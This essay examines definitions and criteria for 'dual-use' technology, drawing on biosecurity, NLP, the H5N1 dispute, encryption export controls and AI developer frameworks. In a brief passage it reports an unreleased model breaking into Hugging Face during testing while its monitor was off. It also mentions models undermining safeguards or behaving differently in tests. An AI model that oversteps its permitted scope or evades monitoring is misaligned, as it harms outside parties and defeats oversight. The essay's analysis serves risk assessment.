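The dual-use label is also not enough to justify concern. Whiteboards help capabilities researchers think, and nobody in AI safety wants to keep whiteboards from them. *Cyborgism* gives a reason why AI tools might matter more. On its view, much progress in capabilities comes from trial and error with little understanding of how intelligence works, so these researchers might gain a lot from thinking better. Whether they would is an empirical question, and the post offers intuitions rather than measurements.

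### Narrower definitions from the life sciences

One response to the universality objection is to define "dual-use" more narrowly, so that it excludes scissors. If that worked, the fact that a technology is dual-use might become a good reason for concern.

Miller and Selgelid did little to narrow the label. They wrote that a piece of research "sometimes" has the potential for bad uses as well as good ones, and that the researcher's problem comes from what other people might do with it, such as stealing dangerous agents or building on the published work. In the 2008 book version, they advised scientists to avoid some projects "when the potential for harmful misuse is great". This is sensible advice, but it depends on how great the potential is, so a scientist who knows only that a project is dual-use cannot tell whether it applies.

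Resnik (2008), in *What is “Dual Use” Research?*, complained that Miller and Selgelid had never clearly defined their main term. He wanted a definition that was neither too narrow nor too wide. As an example of what a narrow definition could miss, he gave a 2005 paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu that modeled how terrorists might contaminate the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. A definition that listed dangerous microbes and chemicals would not have covered the paper, because the work consisted of equations. Yet the Department of Health and Human Services was concerned enough to ask the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, not to publish it. The editors met officials to hear their concerns, but published it because they judged that it would help public health agencies prevent an attack or limit its effects.

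A definition that is too broad subjects harmless research to forms and reviews, and Resnik noted that scientists already faced many of both. He thought the US biosecurity board's wording for dual-use research of concern was helpful but incomplete. It covered research that one can "reasonably anticipate" others will directly misapply to pose a threat. Resnik asked, but did not answer, whether that meant any chance above zero, or 5%, or 10%, and whether a threat had to involve one death, a hundred deaths or a million dollars in losses.

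Answering Resnik's questions requires a probability and a size of harm, which make up h(T), and a cut-off, which is c. The narrow definition can therefore exclude scissors only after someone has made the judgement of risk that the broad definition left out. The same difficulty came up in the *Cyborgism* thread. One commenter doubted that a cyborg would be "sufficiently aligned" unless the human was in control, and another asked whether "sufficiently" meant a 99% chance of killing less than 1% of humanity or a 50% chance of killing less than half.

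Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, includes a judgement about risk in the definition of a dual-use problem. On this definition, a dual-use problem arises when someone is considering a project likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, when people could use that knowledge in both morally desirable and undesirable ways, and when the risk of undesirable use is high enough to make it unclear whether the project is permissible. The last condition excludes cases like scissors, where the risk of misuse is too low to raise that doubt. This means that nobody can establish that a project poses a dual-use problem without first weighing its risks, so the label cannot replace that assessment.

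### Forge on threats and context

Forge took up Resnik's challenge and produced the most developed of these definitions. He thought that looking for a fixed list was a mistake, because whether an item is dual-use depends on whether anyone is able and willing to put it to bad use, and this changes with time and place. For example, the threat of car bombs in Northern Ireland was lower when he wrote than ten years earlier, and he assumed that Iceland had no such threat. On his account, scissors become dual-use only at an airport, from the security screen until the passenger leaves the baggage claim.

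His definition covers knowledge, technologies and physical objects. An item is dual-use if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a sufficiently high risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone can use it in an improvised weapon. He uses "risk" for designed weapons because few groups can develop them and those that can seldom announce an intention to use them. For improvised weapons he uses "threat", which means that some group intends the bad use.

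Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser and also an ingredient of improvised bombs, so Australia and Saudi Arabia already regulated its supply. Forge accepts it as dual-use but sees no point in restricting knowledge of how to make it, because the chemistry is at first-year university level and the industrial process is widely known. The case for restricting knowledge is different for a spraying technique that turns a bacterium into a fine mist to kill gypsy moths. The technique also works on anthrax, because the two bacteria are very similar. Forge observes that once people know how to make such a weapon, they know it for all time, whereas a government that fails to stop one delivery of fertiliser can still stop the next.

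Forge's definition avoids the universality objection because it excludes most scissors and most mobile phones, and it makes sense to say that whatever remains deserves some care. He assumes from the start that any item in the category needs some form of regulation. But the terms "sufficiently high" and "sufficiently great" raise Resnik's unanswered questions again. Forge acknowledges that risk and threat are hard to estimate, and an official must estimate them before applying the label.

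Applying the label also depends on values. Forge counts all weapons innovation as bad, including work by friendly states for their own defence, and he admits that he does not argue for this in the paper. Someone who approves of a defensive weapon could accept all his facts about a technology and still classify it differently. He concludes that anyone who applies the label should state the values behind it.

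His definition also fits much of AI poorly because it focuses on weapons. It would cover a chemistry model that helps design a nerve agent, but not a safety technique that helps an honest company build a more capable model too soon. It would cover software that a government uses to find dissidents only if we stretched the meaning of "weapon".

### A definition and checklist for language research

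In *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues tried to define dual use for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They wanted the definition to reflect what people in the field thought, so they ran an anonymous online survey from April to June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and advertised it on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed the survey, and the analysis uses only their answers. Most of the 48 worked in universities, and all but a few were in Europe or North America.

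Respondents saw a draft definition of dual use that covered "any task that can be intentionally used for a harmful (secondary) purpose". Of these respondents, 56% agreed with it, but most found it too vague and asked what counted as a "task" or as "harmful". The final version defines dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research products that people developed without harmful intent. It concerns harm to anyone, particularly marginalised groups.

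This definition excludes harm that nobody intends, such as a translation system that reproduces gender stereotypes, and work whose main use is already harmful. Kaffee and colleagues put software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend in the second group. Unlike Forge's definition, theirs isn't restricted to weapons, so it can include surveillance and disinformation. But like the earlier definitions, it requires somebody with bad intentions, so it leaves out loss of control and the spread of safety techniques to honest competitors.

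These exclusions depend on the kind of harm and who intends it, not on how likely or serious the harm is, so the universality objection still applies within NLP. The survey is good evidence of this. Respondents listed possible harms for the tasks they worked on and rated each task's vulnerability to misuse from 1 to 5. They named harms in all eleven research areas with at least three answers, most often manipulation, oppression and surveillance. Applications of NLP had the highest average rating, at 4.3. Research on ethics came second, at 4.1, partly because respondents feared that companies would use it to make themselves look responsible. Information retrieval and text mining had the lowest, at 2.7.

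The label was not enough to rank these areas, so the researchers needed ratings. Those ratings are weak evidence, because an average could come from three people rating their own work. Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge that people who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, though at least one critic, who commented "Please don't ruin science," also finished it.

About 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% said they thought about it often or always. When asked about precautions, 31.8% said they took none, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7% said they tried to choose tasks they thought were hard to misuse, but didn't describe how they could tell. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support. Because the respondents were self-selected, they probably take more care than their field as a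 whole, so the figures for the whole field may well be worse.

Kaffee and colleagues responded with an eight-question checklist for researchers to complete while planning a project and again before publication. The first question is whether they have stated the intended use of what they produce. The next four cover whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The last three cover whether the researchers used available resources to limit misuse, received relevant ethics training and obtained ethics board approval.

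RLHF, the training method from the first section, would get a "yes" to all four questions about harmful uses, as would most general methods for processing text. None of the questions covers how likely the harmful use is, how much damage it would do, or whether the people involved could already do the same thing. A conference would lose much of its programme if it rejected every paper with a "yes", and would learn little from the forms if it accepted them all. The checklist can still be worth completing, because a researcher who has never thought about surveillance will have to think about it. Kaffee and colleagues themselves call checklists a starting point and not the goal.

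### A guide to the imagination

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner makes a similar defence of the term for AI safety. He says that no definition of dual use can fully determine which technologies are good to research. He recommends treating the idea as "a guide to the imagination", a reminder to weigh what a researcher wants from a technology against its possible bad effects. He starts by asking whether other people would also want the technology and what they could do with it besides alignment.

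The universality objection is much weaker against this use of the term. The answer to the first question is nearly always "yes", but Steiner wants vivid answers about particular people and uses. He suggests listing the later technologies a project is likely to affect, then writing short stories about both its intended use and its dual use. He expects the results to differ for every research topic, since they depend on specific beliefs about technology and society, and he gives few general rules.

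The stories do not show how much weight each possibility deserves, so Steiner has to judge that himself. He is less worried about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about alignment research that helps unlock entirely new capabilities. Both kinds are dual-use, and other people would like to use both, but they differ in how much they would change what AI systems can do.

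## Which criteria pick out the technologies that need special concern?

Regulators, biosecurity specialists and AI companies have tried to make judgements like Steiner's more systematic. Between them they use six main criteria: how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could reverse it, how much harm the technology adds to what is already possible, how much access and skill someone would need to misuse it, whether attackers or defenders gain more, whether outsiders can tell harmful uses from harmless ones, and whether controls can work.

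Most of these criteria bear on h(T), the expected harm from a technology. Whether harmful uses can be told apart from others and controlled bears more on c, the level of expected harm at which special care becomes worthwhile. Even when the danger is real, special care is not worthwhile if it cannot find or stop the harmful uses.

### Lists of worrying experiments

Biologists began with a list of seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them. The list, from the National Research Council's 2004 report, included making a vaccine ineffective, helping a pathogen resist drugs or evade detection, and making it spread more easily or infect new species. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, set out seven similar categories. President Trump's order of May 2025 used nearly the same outcomes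 to define dangerous gain-of-function research, and added the requirement that the work could have significant consequences for society. The 2026 funding ban applies to such research, whereas earlier policies mostly required reviews.

A list is easy to use because a virologist can check a planned experiment against it without estimating how many terrorists know how to grow viruses. But a list misses dangers that its drafters did not foresee, such as Resnik's example of equations about botulinum toxin in milk.

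It also transfers badly to other fields. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote the NSABB's categories for generative AI. In their version, the category for disrupting immunity covers language models outpacing the tools for checking content, such as watermarks and fact-checking software. Much of the field would end up on the list, because language models whose writing gets past a detector are ordinary, unlike viruses that defeat a vaccine.

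Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, proposed a decision framework in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012). An assessor first rates the risk of misuse by asking how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm could follow and how soon. The assessor then rates its "governability", which depends on factors such as whether the technology consists of equipment or knowledge, how fast it is advancing and how many countries have it. An assessor can use the framework on a technology that isn't on any list, but must still decide how far a low rating for accessibility offsets a high one for harm.

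### Severity and reversibility

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which abilities of its models need special tests and safeguards. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
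- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

These conditions date from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company announced that it would rewrite the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, still applied the framework to the new Astra model and linked to the 2025 announcement.

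Resnik asks how probable and how large a harm must be, and OpenAI's severity condition settles only the size. OpenAI does require a plausible causal path to the harm, but that doesn't set a minimum probability, because a plausible path can still be very unlikely. The minimum size is high. A fraud that took $1,000 from each of a million people would cost $1 billion, well under one per cent of the lowest figure that could qualify. OpenAI says it deals with smaller harms through other safety work.

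The reversibility condition is sensible because a company has less need to prepare in advance for a harm that people can notice and correct after it starts. In the same update, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find no technical ground for the exclusion except the reversibility condition. He accepts the condition's purpose but doubts that persuasion counts as reversible, because people persuaded by an AI might not want to undo the effect.

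Losing control of the means of causing harm can also be irreversible, even before any harm has happened, as with Forge's spraying technique or the publication of model weights. A company that considers only whether the eventual harm is reversible could take such a release too lightly, because its last chance to prevent the harm may come years earlier.

OpenAI's framework includes measurability as a criterion because a company cannot set a threshold for something it cannot test, even though measurability has no bearing on how bad an outcome would be. Mowshowitz objects that the framework therefore applies only to specific, named things that might go wrong. OpenAI partly meets this objection with a second tier of "research categories" for abilities that fail one of the conditions but could still contribute to severe harm. This tier includes a model's ability to replicate itself, undermine its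 safeguards, and perform differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI promises further study of these risks and some safeguards, such as assuming the worst plausible score when a model may be hiding its ability.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, which the US government assessed for open weights in 2024, is a difference between two amounts of harm. If H is the total harm to expect from some kind of misuse, then

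marginal risk = H(with the technology) − H(without it).

A new brand of scissors has a marginal risk close to zero, because anyone who wants to stab somebody already has the means.

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step test for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with any added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

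Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found no evidence of marginal risk in four, which dealt with spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biosecurity. For example, language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet. The studies can still be right that an attack is possible, even if they didn't measure what a model adds to it.

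The evidence was much better for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make these with photo-editing software, but anyone can adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the adapted version. Kapoor and colleagues cited real incidents in which people had used open models to make such images.

Severity and marginal risk therefore rank these dangers in opposite orders. The marginal risk from sexual images made without consent was well documented in 2024, but such images do not approach OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A biological attack could easily pass that threshold, but there was little evidence that models made one more likely. On that evidence, a regulator who required both criteria would have tracked neither danger, while one who accepted either would have tracked both.

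The result also depends on what the analyst means by "without the technology". Kapoor and colleagues allow an open release to be compared with the present state of the world, or with the same model offered through a company's own servers, with safeguards that users sometimes get around. OpenAI compares against the tools available in about 2021. A fixed baseline like this reveals gradual increases. Suppose each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 10% over the model before. No single release looks alarming, but by the tenth model the chance is about 160% higher than it was originally. A comparison with the latest rival product would miss this cumulative increase. But a comparison with 2021 counts help that people can now get from many other models, so it may overstate what withholding one more would achieve.

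Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject part of this reasoning. They agree that a publication adds less risk if attackers would have discovered the same thing themselves. But they argue that researchers should not justify a publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same result, or that it adds only a little to what is already in print. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

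Suppose ten research groups can each publish a dangerous method. Each group can truthfully say that its own paper adds almost nothing, because the other nine could publish the method too. The method becomes public because all ten reason this way. Shevlane and Dafoe's proposed rule prevents this, but only if most of the groups follow it. A group that withholds its paper while the others publish loses the credit and prevents little harm.

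OpenAI's framework partly takes the opposite approach, allowing the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Competitors under the same pressure could each invoke such a clause.

### Access and skill

A dangerous technology is less worrying if the people who want to misuse it cannot obtain it or make it work. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers of middling ability, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone", because the least able cannot apply what they read and the most able could have discovered it for themselves.

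Which groups gain a new ability depends on what a researcher releases. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that had not quite reached it. Working code helps less skilled people, since experts could have written it from the paper. Trained weights help people who lack the money to train a model. A researcher can therefore publish the insight and hold back the code or weights, although other people may then produce and share their own.

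A 2022 experiment shows how much a technology's risk depends on which skill is scarce. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for drugs, had software that proposed new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they had it look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons.

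The experiment is strong evidence that a model built for medicine can be turned to a weapon-related task with little effort, but much weaker evidence that chemical attacks became more likely. The company made none of the molecules, and nobody checked the predicted scores in a laboratory. An attacker would still have to obtain ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned by it, and deliver it. States and terrorists had also found lethal chemicals without AI. The software might add more risk by proposing unfamiliar substances that are absent from control lists, but the attacker would then also have to find out whether they worked.

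### A trial with novices

Biologists call abilities that are hard to learn by reading *tacit knowledge*. Keeping cells free of contamination, or recognising by eye that they are unhealthy, usually takes practice and a teacher. If such knowledge is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, a chatbot that answers virology questions well may not help a beginner much.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use large language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the process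 of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

The participants had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They had to choose the materials themselves from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

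The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be evidence that the models hindered anyone.

The result is not good evidence that the models failed to help, either. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models either cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

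The group with AI models did better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The share of participants who reached a given step was also higher in that group for 21 of the 22 steps monitored. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. An analysis chosen after the results are known deserves less weight than a planned one, but this estimate points in the same direction as the step-by-step data.

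The trial also suggests why good test scores had not led to more success. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users, and 40% never uploaded an image to a model.

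The trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the process into separate tasks. Both make the completion rates too high as a guide to an attack. But an attacker could have years instead of eight weeks, some training in biology, and a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Developers' biological thresholds

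OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give them. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before releasing such a model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI would then stop further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

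The novice trial is close to a direct test of the High threshold, because the internet without language models is a fair stand-in for the tools of 2021. Even a larger trial could not settle whether the models crossed that threshold, though, because OpenAI does not say how much help is "meaningful". For the core tasks, the trial's statistical model put the most likely improvement at 1.32 times, which would raise the internet group's completion rate from 6.6% to about 9%. Whether such a rise matters depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how many deaths one success could cause, and a laboratory trial cannot measure either.

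Anthropic has a similar threshold, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stronger protections. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had.

Anthropic's decision and the trial are consistent because they place the burden of proof differently. Anthropic adds protections unless it can show that the help is small, whereas researchers running a conventional trial assume no effect until the data show one. Anthropic's approach seems better when the possible harm is an epidemic and the precaution is a filter that inconveniences some biologists. It would be harder to defend for a precaution as disruptive as halting development.

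### Attack and defence

An ability that helps attackers may help defenders more. A technology's *offence-defence balance* is how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe extend the idea to pieces of knowledge, asking whether defenders would have learned the same thing anyway, whether a good defence is possible, and what it would take to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

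Software flaws often do well on this test because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically, after which knowledge of the flaw is little use to an attacker. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the remedy was to replace locks by hand all over the world. Knowledge of how to enrich uranium does even worse, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a shelter against a nuclear attack.

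In biology, knowing how a virus works can lead to a vaccine, but not always. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and even a successful vaccine has to reach people before the virus does.

Shevlane and Dafoe were more pessimistic about AI than about software, because AI can imitate people. They described criminals who used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update cannot fix. Detection software can help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and a phone company would have to monitor private calls to use it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

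Their contrast between AI and software was clearer in 2020, before AI systems became good at finding software flaws. OpenAI now says that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A defender with this ability can find and fix the flaws first. But Kapoor and colleagues note that attackers have an advantage, because they need only one flaw that works while defenders have to deal with them all. Which side gains more probably depends on who gets the model first and how quickly organisations install fixes. For example, a hospital with old equipment may be slow to benefit when an AI finds a flaw for the manufacturer.

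### Telling harmful uses from harmless ones

Even a very dangerous technology may be manageable if its harmful uses look different from its harmless ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) studied this problem in arms control, where one state has to judge what another is doing. According to *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), they define *distinguishability* as how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and *integration* as how widely and deeply the technology is built into both sectors.

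On this account, technologies with low distinguishability and high integration are the hardest to monitor. Inspectors need a great deal of information to identify a military use when distinguishability is low. If integration is also high, collecting that information would expose other military secrets, so states refuse to let the inspectors in.

Hickey argues that foundation models tend to be in this position. The same computers can run climate models or military simulations, and a model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics decide whom to treat on a battlefield. He rates civilian and military uses as very hard to tell apart for algorithms, hard for data, and somewhat easier for computing power. The uses may be easier to distinguish once someone has adapted a model to a weapon, because adapting it takes time, money and special equipment.

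A company trying to stop criminals faces the same problem. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer who monitors a closed model still has to distinguish legitimate requests to find software flaws from malicious ones. Anthropic and the US government disagreed over such a request in June 2026. The distinction is sometimes easier in biology, because a novice has few innocent reasons to ask how to make a dangerous virus spread better, though a vaccine researcher may need to ask nearly the same thing.

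A technology's military and civilian uses can be hard to tell apart even when the technology isn't dangerous. A spreadsheet program looks the same whether its owner is planning troop movements or grocery deliveries, but spreadsheets don't need inspection. Vaynman and Volpe's criterion of distinguishability is useful after other criteria have identified a serious harm, because it helps show whether a control can target that harm or must restrict everyone.

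### Whether controls can work

What follows from Tucker's question about governability depends on whether the technology has already spread. If it has, and nobody can control it, officials may reasonably spend their effort elsewhere, as Forge would with the chemistry of ammonium nitrate. But poor prospects for controlling a technology after its release are also a reason to take more care before inventing or publishing it.

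AI developers can still filter requests at that earlier stage, watch for misuse and give some customers more access than others. OpenAI's framework requires such safeguards before the company releases a dangerous model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, criticizes the framework's sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

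In the incident that prompted the 2026 rewrite, Constantin reports, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had a monitoring system but was not running it on that model, because the decision to use it relied on an estimate of the model's abilities that turned out to be too low. OpenAI now requires stricter monitoring when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required.

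### The dispute over H5N1

In 2011 two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus seldom infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Both groups had altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. They argued that knowing which changes made this possible would help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in nature.

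The work met the criteria for concern about as clearly as any research could. It made a pathogen more transmissible, a result on the 2004 and 2007 lists, and the possible harm was a pandemic. In December 2011 the NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The US government would arrange for people with a legitimate need to receive those details.

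The board reversed itself in March 2012. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and twelve to six to support full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within months.

The revised papers were clearer about the danger, and Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The board also heard more about how the results could help with monitoring birds. It concluded that the papers would not immediately enable misuse. The alternative, sending the details only to the right people, had begun to look impractical because nobody had a working system for it.

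Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that many scholars questioned whether this kind of work protected public health, and critics thought the experiments created an unprecedented risk for the sake of knowledge. The US later froze funding for some gain-of-function research until 2017.

Between December and March, the estimates of how deadly the virus was, how useful the results would be and whether partial secrecy could work all changed, while the list and the category of experiment stayed the same. Even then, six of the eighteen members who voted on Fouchier's paper weighed the evidence differently from the rest. The criteria had correctly identified the research as needing scrutiny, but they did not settle what the board should do with it. The laboratories already had the altered viruses when the board met, so the board could only decide who would read about them.

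## Where has the label misled people?

The H5N1 dispute at least concerned the right experiments, but in other cases people have recognised that a technology is dual-use and then taken precautions against the wrong thing. Governments restricted software that defenders needed as much as attackers did. AI companies judged requests by their wording when the danger depended on who was asking. In 2026, a test run by trusted staff led to a real attack on another company because the AI systems being tested did something nobody had asked for.

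### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the codebreaking of the Second World War, the US government treated encryption as military equipment, and in November 1954 it added encryption to the Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons that need an export licence. Few people had reason to object, since nearly all the customers were armed forces and governments.

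By the 1960s, banks needed encryption to protect money transfers. In 1975 the government itself introduced a standard for commercial use, and in the 1990s online shops needed encryption to accept card numbers. Encryption was still on the Munitions List, so a company needed the same kind of licence as an arms manufacturer to sell a product with strong encryption abroad.

From 1992, companies could export some products more easily if they kept the key to 40 bits. The number of possible keys, N, depends on the length of the key in bits, k:

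N = 2ᵏ

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work for an attacker who tries every key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a network of ordinary 1990s computers to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many for any computer to search.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, produced an American edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. Getting the American edition was so much trouble that most people used the weaker one, even in the United States. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message encrypted by the international edition, using spare computing time at his institute.

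The rules therefore weakened security for the public they were meant to protect. Many web servers kept accepting the short export keys long after the law stopped requiring them. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could force modern browsers and servers to use these keys, then break them. The affected websites included that of the National Security Agency (NSA), which had helped set the export limits.

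People abroad could get strong encryption despite the export rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread overseas through the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years without bringing charges. His supporters published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books, and readers abroad scanned it into their computers. Foreign companies also sold their own encryption.

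The controls did have a serious purpose. Weak encryption in popular products let American intelligence agencies read more foreign communications, and the controls may have delayed the spread of strong encryption by several years. How much intelligence that delay produced is secret, so outsiders can see the policy's drawbacks much more clearly than its benefits.

In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, where the United States lists dual-use items. Calling encryption dual-use helped correct the earlier weapons label, which did not reflect its civilian customers. Even after the move, exporters could use 56-bit keys only if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys, and the government did not drop most of its restrictions on retail products until 2000. Encryption is still on the dual-use list today, although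 officials have changed how strictly they control it.

### The rule on intrusion software

CoCom's successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and now has 42 member states. Members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but the arrangement is not a treaty, and each government has to put the lists into its own law. In December 2013, members added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list.

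They wanted to stop Western companies from selling surveillance tools to governments that abuse human rights. Researchers and journalists had found that spyware from companies such as Gamma, which sold FinFisher, and Italy's Hacking Team was being used against activists and reporters. It let buyers read a target's messages or switch on their computer's microphone.

The members defined intrusion software by what it does. It must evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It must also take or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with such software, and the technology needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, since otherwise anyone crossing a border with an infected phone might have become an exporter.

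Defenders do these things too. Companies hire *penetration testers* to break into their systems and report how they did it. Someone who discovers a flaw in a program often writes a short piece of code that exploits it, to prove to the developer that the flaw is real. That code can meet the definition of intrusion software, and an explanation of how to write it can count as technology for developing such software.

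In May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to put the entry into American law. The rule would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the bureau acknowledged that some penetration-testing products would need one. Security researchers and technology companies sent hundreds of comments, most of them hostile.

A major objection was that the proposal could delay reports of security flaws. A researcher in one country often reports a flaw to a developer in another, whose engineers may be in several more. Under American law, telling a foreign colleague in the same office about a controlled technology can also count as an export. A licence can take weeks, and an attacker may find the same flaw in that time. Google and Facebook both opposed the proposal, and Google argued that it would make the world less secure.

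Because published information was exempt, a researcher could lawfully publish a flaw where criminals could read it, but might have needed a licence to report it privately to the developer who could fix it. The later rule on AI model weights had a similar gap.

Critics also pointed out that the rule would not bind attackers, who do not apply for licences, or companies in countries outside the arrangement. It might therefore have slowed defenders most. Export controls hindered some defensive work even without the American rule. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of uncertainty about that country's version of the controls. Researchers at the contest were to demonstrate flaws in phones so that manufacturers could fix them.

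The Bureau never put the 2015 proposal into force. The United States went back to the other members, who agreed to changes in December 2017. The new text exempts technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. It also replaces the broad terms "operating" and "communicating with" intrusion software by "command and control", which better describes what an attacker does with a compromised machine.

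The American version took effect in March 2022 and contains a broad exception for cybersecurity exports. Eligibility depends partly on the country and on whether the customer is a government. An exporter also cannot use the exception if it knows the customer will use the product on a computer system without the owner's permission. Permission is a good criterion because it usually distinguishes a penetration test from an attack, even when both use the same software.

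The case for some control remained strong throughout. In July 2015, while the American comment period was still open, an intruder published Hacking Team's internal documents, which showed dealings with governments including those of Sudan and Ethiopia. The following year, Italy revoked the company's general export licence and required it to seek permission for individual sales outside the EU. Italy could do this because its control list had an entry for intrusion software that covered Hacking Team's products, and a country without such an entry would have had fewer ways to act.

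The 2013 text failed because it described a kind of software when the aim was to identify a kind of customer. The danger was real, and the products were dual-use. Wassenaar's criteria for listing an item include whether governments can specify it clearly and objectively. The 2013 definition was fairly clear, but it described software that both sides needed.

### The same question from different people

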